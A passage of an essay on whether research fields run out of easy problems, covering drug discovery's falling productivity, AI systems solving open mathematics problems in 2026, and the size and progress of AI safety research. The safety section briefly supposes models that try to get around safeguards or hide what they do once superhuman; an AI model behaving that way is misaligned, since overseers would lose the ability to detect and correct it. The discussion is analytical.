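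This competition causes depletion indirectly, by pushing companies out of areas where research succeeded, such as bacterial infections, and into areas where it has mostly failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease. The problems still worth solving are therefore harder on average. The competition is not depletion in itself, because a new antibiotic might be as easy to discover as it was in 1960 and still not be worth developing.

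The other three causes are not depletion:

- **Stricter regulation.** The US tightened its rules in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, and later scandals led to further requirements that regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell now puts this down to society's expectations more than to regulators themselves. In the 1950s doctors experimented on patients in ways that few people would accept today.
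- **Loosely controlled spending.** Research was very profitable until about 2000, so companies tended to respond to problems by adding money and staff. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but its research spending is now larger than its profits.
- **Overconfidence in brute force.** Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the rapid screening of huge numbers of compounds would improve a drug's chances of working in people.

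Regulation can explain only part of the fall, which began more than a decade before the 1962 law. Spending habits are also a poor explanation for the period after 2000, because returns were falling by then and companies had more reason to be careful. The fourth cause raises the question of why such large improvements in screening made so little difference.

### Why a slightly better test beats a much faster one

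Scannell and Bosley's answer depends on *predictive validity*, which is how well a test predicts the outcome that matters. For a drug, the test might measure its effect on cells in a dish or on mice, and the outcome is its effect on patients. They measure predictive validity as the correlation between the two. At 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as a trial in patients would, and at 0 it ranks them no better than chance.

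In their model, each candidate has a test score and a true quality in patients, both normally distributed. A company keeps the candidates that score above a threshold. In one comparison, they assume that a tenth of candidates are good and that a tenth would pass each test. When there are several tests, their scores correlate with one another as closely as they do with the results in patients.

| Tests used in sequence | Correlation with results in patients | Candidates screened per good drug found |
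|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |

One in ten candidates is good, so a perfect test would need ten candidates for each good drug. The test with a correlation of 0.9 passes about 70% of the good candidates, so it needs about 14. A test with a correlation of 0.7 passes slightly less than half of the good candidates, and a second test of the same quality rejects about a third of the good ones that remain. Adding more mediocre tests therefore loses more good drugs. In this comparison, the candidates that pass the single accurate test are also more likely to be good than those that pass the mediocre tests.

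Screening more candidates is a weak substitute for a better test. In the model, a candidate's expected quality is its test score multiplied by the correlation, with both quality and score measured in standard deviations above the average. Suppose a company picks candidates that score in the top one in 10,000, at least 3.7 standard deviations above average. A candidate at that threshold has an expected quality of 2.2 if the correlation is 0.6, but only 1.9 if it is 0.5. To get back to 2.2 at the lower correlation, the company needs a score of about 4.5, which only one candidate in 250,000 reaches, so it has to screen 25 times as many candidates. If the correlation drops to 0.4, it has to screen about 8,000 times as many as at 0.6.

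This happens because very high scores are rare in a normal distribution. Screening ten times as many candidates raises the threshold by only about half a standard deviation, whereas a change in the correlation affects the value of the whole score. Similarly, in the search models, ten times as many draws barely improved the best result when very good results were rare enough.

Scannell and Bosley find that over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's scores and how well drugs work in patients has a larger effect on the share of chosen candidates that are good drugs than a tenfold change in the number screened. When the correlation is very low, even screening thousands of times as many candidates helps little, because the highest scores mostly reflect quirks of the test. They suspect many people in the industry would consider a difference of 0.1 too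 small to notice.

### How good tests get used up

A small fall in predictive validity could therefore cancel a huge improvement in screening. Scannell and Bosley suggest that such a fall occurred because good tests dropped out of use once they had led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure, for example, predicted well how drugs would work in people, so researchers used them to find effective treatments. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies had little reason to keep using the models. Bad models stay in use for decades because the disease remains uncured and researchers have no better model.

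This version of the depletion argument is more precise than the usual remark about low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley call that remark circular because people who make it often judge how hard the remaining drugs are to find by how much it costs to find them. Researchers could, at least in principle, measure predictive validity separately from cost.

Companies also gave up some good methods for other reasons. In the early 1970s James Black's team developed drugs to reduce stomach acid partly by testing them in live animals. Each round of tests was slow and covered very few compounds, but it showed the effect on acid, the side effects and how the body handled the drug together. By the 1990s companies more often began by finding the molecule that bound most strongly to a single protein. This was faster and easier to standardise, but at first it produced many compounds that later failed because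 they were poor in every other respect.

Nobody has measured how predictive validity changed over time, which is the weak point of the argument. Measuring it would require giving people many drug candidates, including those that had done badly in the laboratory, which is impossible. Scannell and Bosley show that a small decline in predictive validity would be enough to explain Eroom's law, but they present the decline itself as a hypothesis. Success rates in trials are consistent with that hypothesis. Scannell and Bosley report that candidates became more likely to fail than in the 1970s, while Lubroth describes success rates as flat for 50 years. In either case, the new tools did not make companies noticeably better at choosing drugs that work.

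### Since 2010

The decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Scannell's OECD essay describes a modest rise since then, but in his later interview with Lubroth he calls the trend flat. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, so if the trend is flat, spending has grown about as fast, and the industry has not recovered the productivity it lost in the previous 60 years.

According to the OECD essay, which cites a 2020 study by Ringel and colleagues, the main explanation is that genetics gave researchers better tests for some diseases. When a fault in a single gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory model with the same fault. Pammolli and colleagues (2020) also say that cancer research has benefited from biomarkers, which are measurable signs such as a mutation in a tumour. Genetics has been much less useful for common diseases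 in which no single gene has a large effect.

Many diseases with a simple genetic cause are rare, so the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Even if the number of drugs per dollar stays constant, each dollar could therefore help fewer patients, and the total benefit per dollar could fall unless each patient benefits more.

Drug approvals have been high in 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 by 11 September, a pace of about 57 a year. They include zilganersen for Alexander disease, a rare genetic disorder of the brain, and camizestrant for certain breast cancer patients when a particular mutation appears during treatment. Daraxonrasib, for pancreatic cancer, and a tracer for brain scans each count as one approval.

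Trade publications use slightly different definitions. BioSpace's *Cancer, rare disease dominate FDA approvals in H1 2026* (2026) counts 26 novel therapies in the first half of the year, including a gene therapy, up from 19 a year earlier. Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counts 22 in the third quarter.

A single year with many drug approvals is weak evidence of high research productivity, because approvals reflect research that companies began many years earlier and don't show what it cost. Approvals also depend on how well the regulator is working. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) describes lay-offs and repeated changes of leadership at the agency, which can shift approvals from one half-year to the next.

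Success rates are more informative, and they remain low. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and failures account for about 75% of the cost of developing a drug, according to studies cited in *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review.

### The step that limits progress

Because failures cost so much, even a very large improvement in one part of drug research can have little effect on the total cost. Suppose each approved drug costs $1 billion: $100 million to find candidates and $900 million to test them in people, including the nine out of ten that fail. If new tools make finding candidates 100 times cheaper, they save $99 million. But if the remaining diseases are slightly harder and the success rate falls from 10% to 9%, the cost of trials rises to $1 billion, which cancels the saving. Raising the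 success rate to 20% would save $450 million, even if finding candidates cost as much as before.

Better research tools make up for the loss of easy problems only to the extent that they improve the step that limits progress. In drug research, that step has mostly been predicting which candidates will work in patients. Advances in sequencing and chemistry improved other steps for decades, but the number of new drugs per dollar kept falling. The decline stopped where genetics improved the predictions.

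The same distinction applies to drugs designed with AI. A system that proposes 100 times as many molecules, but evaluates them by their effects on a poor laboratory model, only increases the number screened. Scannell told Lubroth that this raises "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". A system trained on data from human tissue or patients' records might predict results in people more accurately, and its ability to handle more candidates would then be an advantage. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that take this approach, though he advises some of them and runs a drug company.

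In the OECD essay, written before the current generation of AI models, Scannell expected AI to have only a modest near-term effect on the industry because the data on poorly treated diseases were so bad. Better data could change that. The effect may also come late, as it did with electricity. American factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt the factories to supply power to each workstation. The clearest sign of progress would be a higher success rate in trials for AI-designed drugs, since more candidates could just lead to more failures.

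Companies have little incentive to develop better disease models for testing drugs, because such models are harder to profit from than new molecules, which can have strong patents. Once a company publishes early trial results, its competitors learn which biological mechanism works and can design their own drugs to target it without having paid for the model. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials based on results from cell and animal models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

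## Mathematics in 2026: a large method gain meets a stock of open problems

Drug research gained better tools for decades, but they did little to improve the step that limits its progress. In pure mathematics, the limiting step is often finding a proof, and AI systems became much better at this within a few months in 2026. Mathematicians had stated most of the problems years or decades earlier, so the year is close to a natural experiment on how a sudden change in method affects progress on existing problems.

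In May OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Many mathematicians considered the disproof AI's most significant result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent a weekend working with AI and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when one polynomial map can undo another. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 6 October it released results on hundreds of open problems at once.

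Later in October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. On 20 November, Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*.

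Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω operations, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best proved upper limit on ω (omega). They cut it from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) by the AI evaluator METR, which saw no sign of acceleration by August. Two months later, OpenAI's release lowered it to 2.25, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports. That step is about 50 times as large as the previous six combined and covers about a third of the remaining distance to 2, the lowest value ω could have. The new method has no practical use yet. Still, anyone who had extrapolated from the record up to 2024 would have concluded that the problem was nearly exhausted.

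### One problem in eleven

For the October release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers, which it sorted into 372 groups of results. Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

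If each group counts as one solved problem, the model solved 9.3% of the problems. The rate of complete solutions is somewhat lower, because some groups contain only partial progress. At the time of release, 127 of the solved problems had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Hindustan Times, 2026). Twelve days later, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) put the number at about 300. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none of which had a Lean proof.

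Mathematicians had failed to solve any of the 4,000 problems, so the set contained none that were easy for them. The model solved one in eleven in a few hours, which suggests that the order of difficulty differs between the model and people. Famous problems were not harder for the model. The results include 90 of the top 500 open problems on a ranking that Mowshowitz cites. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model solved 18% of them and only about 8% of the rest.

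Famous problems may have been easier for the model because people had already done much of the preparatory work. In August, the mathematician Daniel Litt noted in *The End of Mathematics* (2026) that some AI results had a "last mile" flavour, completing a problem after deep recent work by others. The model's breadth of knowledge also helped. Many of the October papers joined ideas from distant branches of mathematics, drawing on more knowledge than any one person has, according to GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy*. On this account, the model succeeded partly by finding results that the burden of knowledge had kept specialists from reaching.

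The successes were also uneven. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist in Edinburgh, saw solutions to about eight of the ten problems he had most hoped to settle in his career. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the 2022 Fields Medal (mathematics' nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize), said that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public was affected. People with such experiences are the most likely to report them, but a rate of about 80% for Fournier-Facio's ten problems, compared with 9% overall, suggests that how hard a problem is for the model depends heavily on the branch of mathematics.

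### Why the list of failures matters

An average of three hours could mean 372 problems of three hours each, or 335 of 20 minutes and 37 of 27 hours. The distribution affects what more computing would achieve. If the successes were spread evenly across three orders of magnitude of computing time, as in the earlier toy model of a field's problems, each tenfold rise in computing solved about 124 of them, and the next tenfold rise would take the success rate from 9% to about 12%. If they bunched around three hours, the remaining problems might need a different method. OpenAI did not release computing times for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

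It also hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. Failed attempts count as research effort, just as a drug company's failed trials do. Including failures, each solution required about 32 hours of computing if every attempt took three hours, or about 100 hours if failed attempts ran for ten.

The same gap affects OpenAI's ten results from August, each of which cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If one attempt in eleven succeeded and failures cost as much as successes, each solution would cost about $21,500. That is still less than most countries pay a mathematician for a year, though it excludes the cost of training the model.

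An earlier test did report its failures. In 2025 a team tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases and matched it in 36, so it fell short in the other eight. Anyone can run the next model on the same problems and see whether it does better on the hard ones. If OpenAI later released 300 more solutions without such a list, readers couldn't tell whether its models had improved or it had posed 3,000 easier questions.

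Some of what the October model could not do was only slightly beyond its ability. It proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. But some solved problems took far more than three hours. Navier–Stokes required a large group of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, at least several hundred times as much as each of the August results.

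Some of the effort was also duplicated. Litt describes three groups that found very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, while OpenAI and Anthropic repeated each other's results. This duplication implies a λ below 1 in the idea production function, because a second laboratory with a similar model adds little if it uses the model on the same famous problems.

### A stock that runs down

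Professional Go players kept their occupation after machines surpassed them, because people can always start another game. In *Quantifying the Mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, which is cumulative because a theorem stays proved, so each solution removes a problem for everybody. Binder finds no precedent in the history of science for this change in mathematics.

The October release raised research productivity, measured in theorems, and reduced the stock of open problems. The roughly 3,600 problems that remain are harder for that model, on average, than the 4,000 it started with. If a new model arrived every three months and solved 9% of the remaining problems, half of the original list would be gone in 21 months. To keep the list at 4,000, mathematicians would have to add about 370 comparable problems every three months.

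They might not manage this, because good problems often come out of work on older ones. Weeks before the release, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies were using open problems as a benchmark for their models. They argued that this could close lines of inquiry prematurely without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed by early October. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that major conjectures are a limited resource that regenerates because mathematicians develop new ones while struggling with the old.

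Matt Zaremsky's group had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a problem in group theory, and had made about one breakthrough a year. OpenAI's solution ended that series of breakthroughs, which shows what can be lost when AI solves an open problem. Nobody yet knows whether mathematics gained or lost by it, because that depends on whether the AI's proof contains ideas as useful as the ones the group would have found on the way.

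Some mathematicians have also begun to withhold problems. According to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), researchers have stopped stating open conjectures at the end of their papers so that bots cannot collect them, and others publish too early because they fear an AI will reach the result first. Several of Litt's colleagues told him they no longer discuss unfinished work. This secrecy leaves fewer problems visible without making any of them harder, and it resembles congestion more than depletion. Rewarding people for posing good problems might reverse it.

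The amount of future research effort is also uncertain. In an MIT survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, about 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in the field since mid-July and 9% thought more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. The answers reflect how people felt during a turbulent month, and worried people may have been more likely to respond.

However, the stock of open problems is not about to run out. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that 99% of current questions would have answers by the end of 2026. The model solved 9% of a list of well-known problems, which suggests that his date was far too early, even allowing for the model's short attempts.

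### New uses for new proofs

Within a week of OpenAI's unit distance result, human researchers had adapted its main technique and disproved another major conjecture. The counterexample had therefore settled one problem and also provided a method for solving others. By August the result had inspired further work in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

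The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis spread almost as quickly. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Simpler proofs make the method available to people who can apply it elsewhere. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, so the refutation also reopened the question of how fast algorithms for those problems could be.

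These cases support the renewal view, but people understood them quickly, which is not true of most of the October papers. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), Geordie Williamson, a mathematician in Sydney, compares two of Alpöge's results. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture showed mathematicians that they had been approaching the problem wrongly, and they soon understood why. The second result, a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, came a month later with no indication of how anyone could have arrived at it.

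The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems, lies somewhere in between. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. On the night of the release, she found the paper impossible to read without AI help, according to her husband's account in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The proof introduces a strange recursive code unlike the ones specialists had tried. She also thought there was a lot to learn from it, and at her request another OpenAI model assembled the key claims from across the paper.

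Renewal therefore seems to depend on how fast people, or other AI systems, can extract a method from a proof. They may be getting faster. The Riemann proof began as 17 million lines of Lean, and others compressed it to 76,000 lines within weeks.

### Theorems or understanding

Bill Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He thought famous results such as Fermat's Last Theorem mattered mainly because trying to prove them led to new mathematics.

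The mathematician David Bessis made his name by solving a classical conjecture, but he considers the definitions he invented along the way a much greater achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he argues that mathematicians rewarded theorems because they were hard to fake, and solving a big conjecture was good evidence that someone had found a new concept. If AI can prove theorems without producing concepts that people can use, a proof is no longer good evidence of one. Bessis also quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought, without a problem that existing concepts can't solve. If Scholze is right, solving open problems en masse could slow the growth of understanding even as the number of theorems rises sharply.

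At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, described the change as a move from a shortage of proofs to an excess. People still have to check each proof, explain it and work it into textbooks and wider theories, and proofs may now arrive faster than people can do this. That work would then limit the pace of progress, as clinical trials do in drug development.

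Suppose a mathematician used to spend nine months finding a proof and three months explaining it well enough for colleagues to use the method. If AI supplies the proof at once, the number of theorems rises enormously, but the number of understood results per mathematician depends on how long explaining takes. If explaining still takes three months, that number rises fourfold. If the AI's proof is so obscure that explaining it takes a year, the number doesn't rise.

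| Output counted | What happened in 2026 | Did research productivity rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Monthly combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January to 743 in July | Yes, for what paper counts are worth |
| Theorems | AI solved hundreds of open problems, at about three hours of computing per success | Yes, by a large factor even if failures count |
| Results that people understand | Experts grasped a few within days and almost none of the October papers at first | Somewhat, within limits set by experts' time |
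| New concepts and questions | Researchers reused one technique within a week, while others withheld conjectures | Too early to tell |

Understanding is hard to count, and a critic could suspect mathematicians of choosing it as their output because machines can now do other parts of their work. In a 2014 book quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Jordan Ellenberg predicted that mathematicians would reclassify whatever machines learned to do as "computation". Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, similarly expects them to keep redefining which parts of their work are technical details. If mathematicians exclude everything a machine can do from their output, better machines can never increase that output.

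But Thurston wrote his remark long before AI could prove anything of interest, so the preference for understanding is not just a reaction to AI's progress in 2026. That preference may still not protect human mathematicians for long. Jacob Tsimerman, another 2026 medallist, doubts that AI will remain bad at building theories, because people made the same prediction about contest problems and then about research.

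A theorem can have value even if nobody understands its proof. For example, the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to guarantee a fast way of computing square roots modulo a prime without random choices. But a person has to understand a technique before applying it to another problem. Aaronson expects the 372 groups of results to lead to all sorts of new work once people understand the ideas in them, unless they leave that to AI as well. He considers it untenable to ask companies to leave open problems alone, since anyone may try to solve them.

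### Why other fields may differ

In mathematics, it is unusually easy to tell success from failure. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof passed several independent computer checks before anyone understood them, whereas a drug candidate needs years of trials. Litt notes that a formal statement can still differ from the English sentence it is meant to express, in ways a reader may miss. That is a small problem compared with finding out whether results in mice will hold in patients.

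Mathematicians also don't need experiments. Defector contrasts them with physicists, who may need a measurement to choose among several consistent theories. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, trying to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity and did not get one.

Mathematics also had lists of thousands of precisely stated problems that could be pasted into a prompt. Biologists and chemists have few such lists. METR notes that peers judge most scientists' work by its quality because no single number measures it.

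Easy checking is not enough on its own to speed up progress, though. METR found by August that people were reporting software vulnerabilities much faster than before. The widely used data-transfer program cURL had 36 in the first half of 2026, up from nine in all of 2025. Yet the chess engine Stockfish, which anyone can test by playing games, was still improving at its usual rate of about 50 rating points a year. One possible reason is that people had used far more computing to look for vulnerabilities. Progress on matrix multiplication also looked no faster than usual in METR's August figures, two months before ω dropped to 2.25.

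## Whether AI safety research has used up its easy problems

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to limit the harm when they don't. They lack the long lists of precisely stated problems and the quick way of checking answers that mathematicians had in 2026, so it is harder to tell whether the field's easy problems are running out. Some researchers think most of the easy work is still to be done. Others think the field's researchers do little except easy work, and a third group thinks its central problem has turned out to be easier than expected.

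Some AI safety researchers study what happens inside a model (interpretability). Others train models to follow human intentions, attack them to find weak points (red-teaming), or look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors (scalable oversight). Still others design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them (control).

### The size of the field

The latest headcount, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. It puts non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, at 500 people, up from 100. The curve he fitted to the technical figures since 2010 grows by 21% a year, doubling in under four years.

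McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, leaving out people who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that his figures for past years were higher than in his 2022 count, and suggested that the current number of technical researchers might be 50–100% higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200.

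The growth rate is uncertain too. McAleese's curve counts each organisation's present staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind contributes 30 safety researchers from 2010 onward. This makes the early totals too high, so the field has probably grown faster than 21% a year.

The number of published papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences.

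| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The language model read only titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

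A broader definition gives a far larger field. *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 11,829 English-language articles with a US author from 2019 to 2024 and puts the US share at 21%. That implies a world total of about 56,000, nearly a hundred times the 585 conference papers from the same years.

### Why its productivity is hard to measure

Conference papers rose more than 15-fold between 2022 and 2025 while McAleese's technical headcount doubled, so papers per person rose nearly eightfold. That ratio is misleading because most of these papers come from people he didn't count. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder.

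No other unit of progress has wide support. Medical researchers can count years of life saved, but the disasters that safety researchers most want to prevent have not happened, so nobody can count how many they have averted. Counting solved problems works no better, because researchers disagree about which problems matter and whether anyone has solved them.

The systems under study also change every year. Potassium still has the properties it had when Davy isolated it, but a safety researcher who fixes a fault in one model may find a different version of it in the next. Progress per researcher could therefore slow because the remaining problems are harder or because new models have replaced the old problems with new ones.

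A safety method that works on today's models may fail on the stronger systems that matter, just as a drug that works in mice may fail in patients. Drug companies eventually learn how well their laboratory tests predicted the results in patients, but safety researchers cannot check their predictions until the stronger systems exist, when a wrong prediction could be dangerous.

### Easy work that nobody has done

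The main argument that much easy work remains is that people have put little effort into the field. In early 2023, about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its team for aligning systems smarter than humans. Slow progress by so few people was weak evidence of how hard the problem was. A few months earlier, Neel Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability, many of them suitable for beginners.

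The argument that easy problems remain still has supporters, although the field is now much larger. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said in 2026 that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. If simple versions of a method work and few people have tried to improve them, easy gains probably remain.

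The conference papers support the same conclusion. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, but only nine are about control and five about model organisms, which are models in which researchers create a fault so they can study it. The gaps may be smaller than these counts suggest, because researchers in the two smaller areas often publish outside these conferences.

However, even a young field can use up its easy problems quickly. The number of safety papers published each year has risen about 20-fold since 2022. If newcomers mostly choose the easiest problems, they could finish in a few years what would have taken the original researchers decades.

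### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that newcomers do choose the easiest problems and that this is the field's main failing. His December 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. *Streetlighting* means working on problems because they are easy rather than because the goal depends on them.

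He explains it partly by selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the evidence people would use to check. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on an easier problem, produces a modest result that anyone can see, and keeps his funding, although it is hard to measure whether his result makes people safer.

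Funders can push a field strongly toward easy problems by renewing only the grants that produce early results, even if no researcher prefers easy problems at the start. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems. After a year, 10% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have results, and funders renew only their grants. That leaves five people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones, so almost 90% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems.

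Wentworth also thinks that when researchers glimpse the core of a hard problem, they see no way to begin, turn to something easier and then find a reason why the easier work is useful. He blames recruitment from university clubs, whose members he thinks rarely have enough technical background to see a starting point. He would rather recruit people with the skills of a postdoctoral physicist.

If he is right, the number of papers is almost useless as a measure of progress. The field could solve easy problems at a growing rate for years without making progress on the problems that determine whether advanced AI is safe. Measured productivity would look excellent, and running out of easy problems would be a minor concern, because solving them wouldn't make advanced AI safe.

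Wentworth assumes that most researchers are streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His account of flinching is also hard to test, since he treats any defence of the easier work as a rationalisation. The selection argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what researchers are thinking. But Wentworth concedes that easy problems could also be the right ones, and selection alone can't show that they aren't. Conference papers fit his description in some ways, since only 27 are about agent foundations, the theoretical work closest to what he favours. But conferences prefer finished experiments to unfinished theory, so the same pattern would appear even if many people were working on the theory.

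### Why some researchers expect alignment to be easier

In the 2010s, many people in the field thought they might have to align a very powerful system correctly on the first try. Some have since become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw no point in more speculative work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

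Transformer describes two main reasons for this change. The first is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they pick up an understanding of human values before anyone tries to align them. In 2019, leading researchers still debated whether AI could ever acquire that understanding. They had in mind systems that learned by trial and error, like AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the game of Go by playing against itself.

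The other reason is that models have improved gradually, which lets researchers learn from mistakes. Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to take control, because training is slow and expensive and progress has been smooth. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Model organisms help with this by letting researchers test a method on a known fault.

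These are method gains, in the terms used for other fields. Training on human text made a problem that had looked nearly impossible easier, though nobody introduced it for safety. Volta's battery similarly made potassium easier to isolate, though it wasn't invented for that purpose. So the optimists can be right even if few problems were easy at the start.

Several of the same people warn that these successes may not last. Leike says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and can still correct it. Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are especially likely as systems pass that point, because they could then hide what they do in many more ways. If so, the remaining problems are much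 harder than those the field has solved, and researchers would get little warning of this from results so far.

Understanding human values is also different from acting on them. A model can describe exactly what its user wants and still do something else.

### How much of the work is done

In early 2026 one alignment researcher estimated that the work of aligning superhuman AI was about 10–20% complete. The researcher first compared alignment with other large technical problems in person-years, the work one person does in a year. Alignment had taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, with a middle estimate of 10,000.

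| Comparison | Total effort in person-years | Where that field stood after about 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | The 1880s, close to done |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | about 3.5 million | About 1950, two decades before the Moon landing |

The researcher judged that alignment was less advanced than steam safety in the 1880s but more advanced than rocketry in 1950, and so needed an amount of work between the two. The researcher based the figure of 10–20% on a list of recent progress, most of it from the past five years.

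The comparison with other fields does little to support that figure. Ten thousand person-years is 33–67% of the effort that steam safety took and 0.3% of the effort behind Apollo, so the answer depends almost entirely on which project alignment resembles more. Language models also produced most of the person-year estimates, which varied widely. The researcher accepts that the scale would be misleading if alignment needs a theory that nobody has yet, because no amount of ordinary work would finish it.

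"Ten per cent done" is also ambiguous when problems get harder. In the earlier example of a field with 1,000 problems, researchers who have solved 300 of the easiest 500 are 60% done by number of problems but only 1% done by effort.

Even if the figure refers to effort, the total would have to reach five to ten times what people have done so far. If cumulative effort grows by 21% a year, that would take 8 to 12 years, and anyone who expects superhuman AI sooner would conclude that the field is moving too slowly.

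### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is the largest line of safety research by number of conference papers, and sparse autoencoders were for a time its most popular method. They address the basic difficulty of interpreting a single neuron's activity. A language model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activity of a model's neurons in terms of a much larger set of *features*, then uses the features to reconstruct the original activity. Researchers train it to minimise

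(reconstruction error)² + c × (total activity of the features)

The first term keeps the description accurate. The second penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers choose c to balance the two, and hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept.

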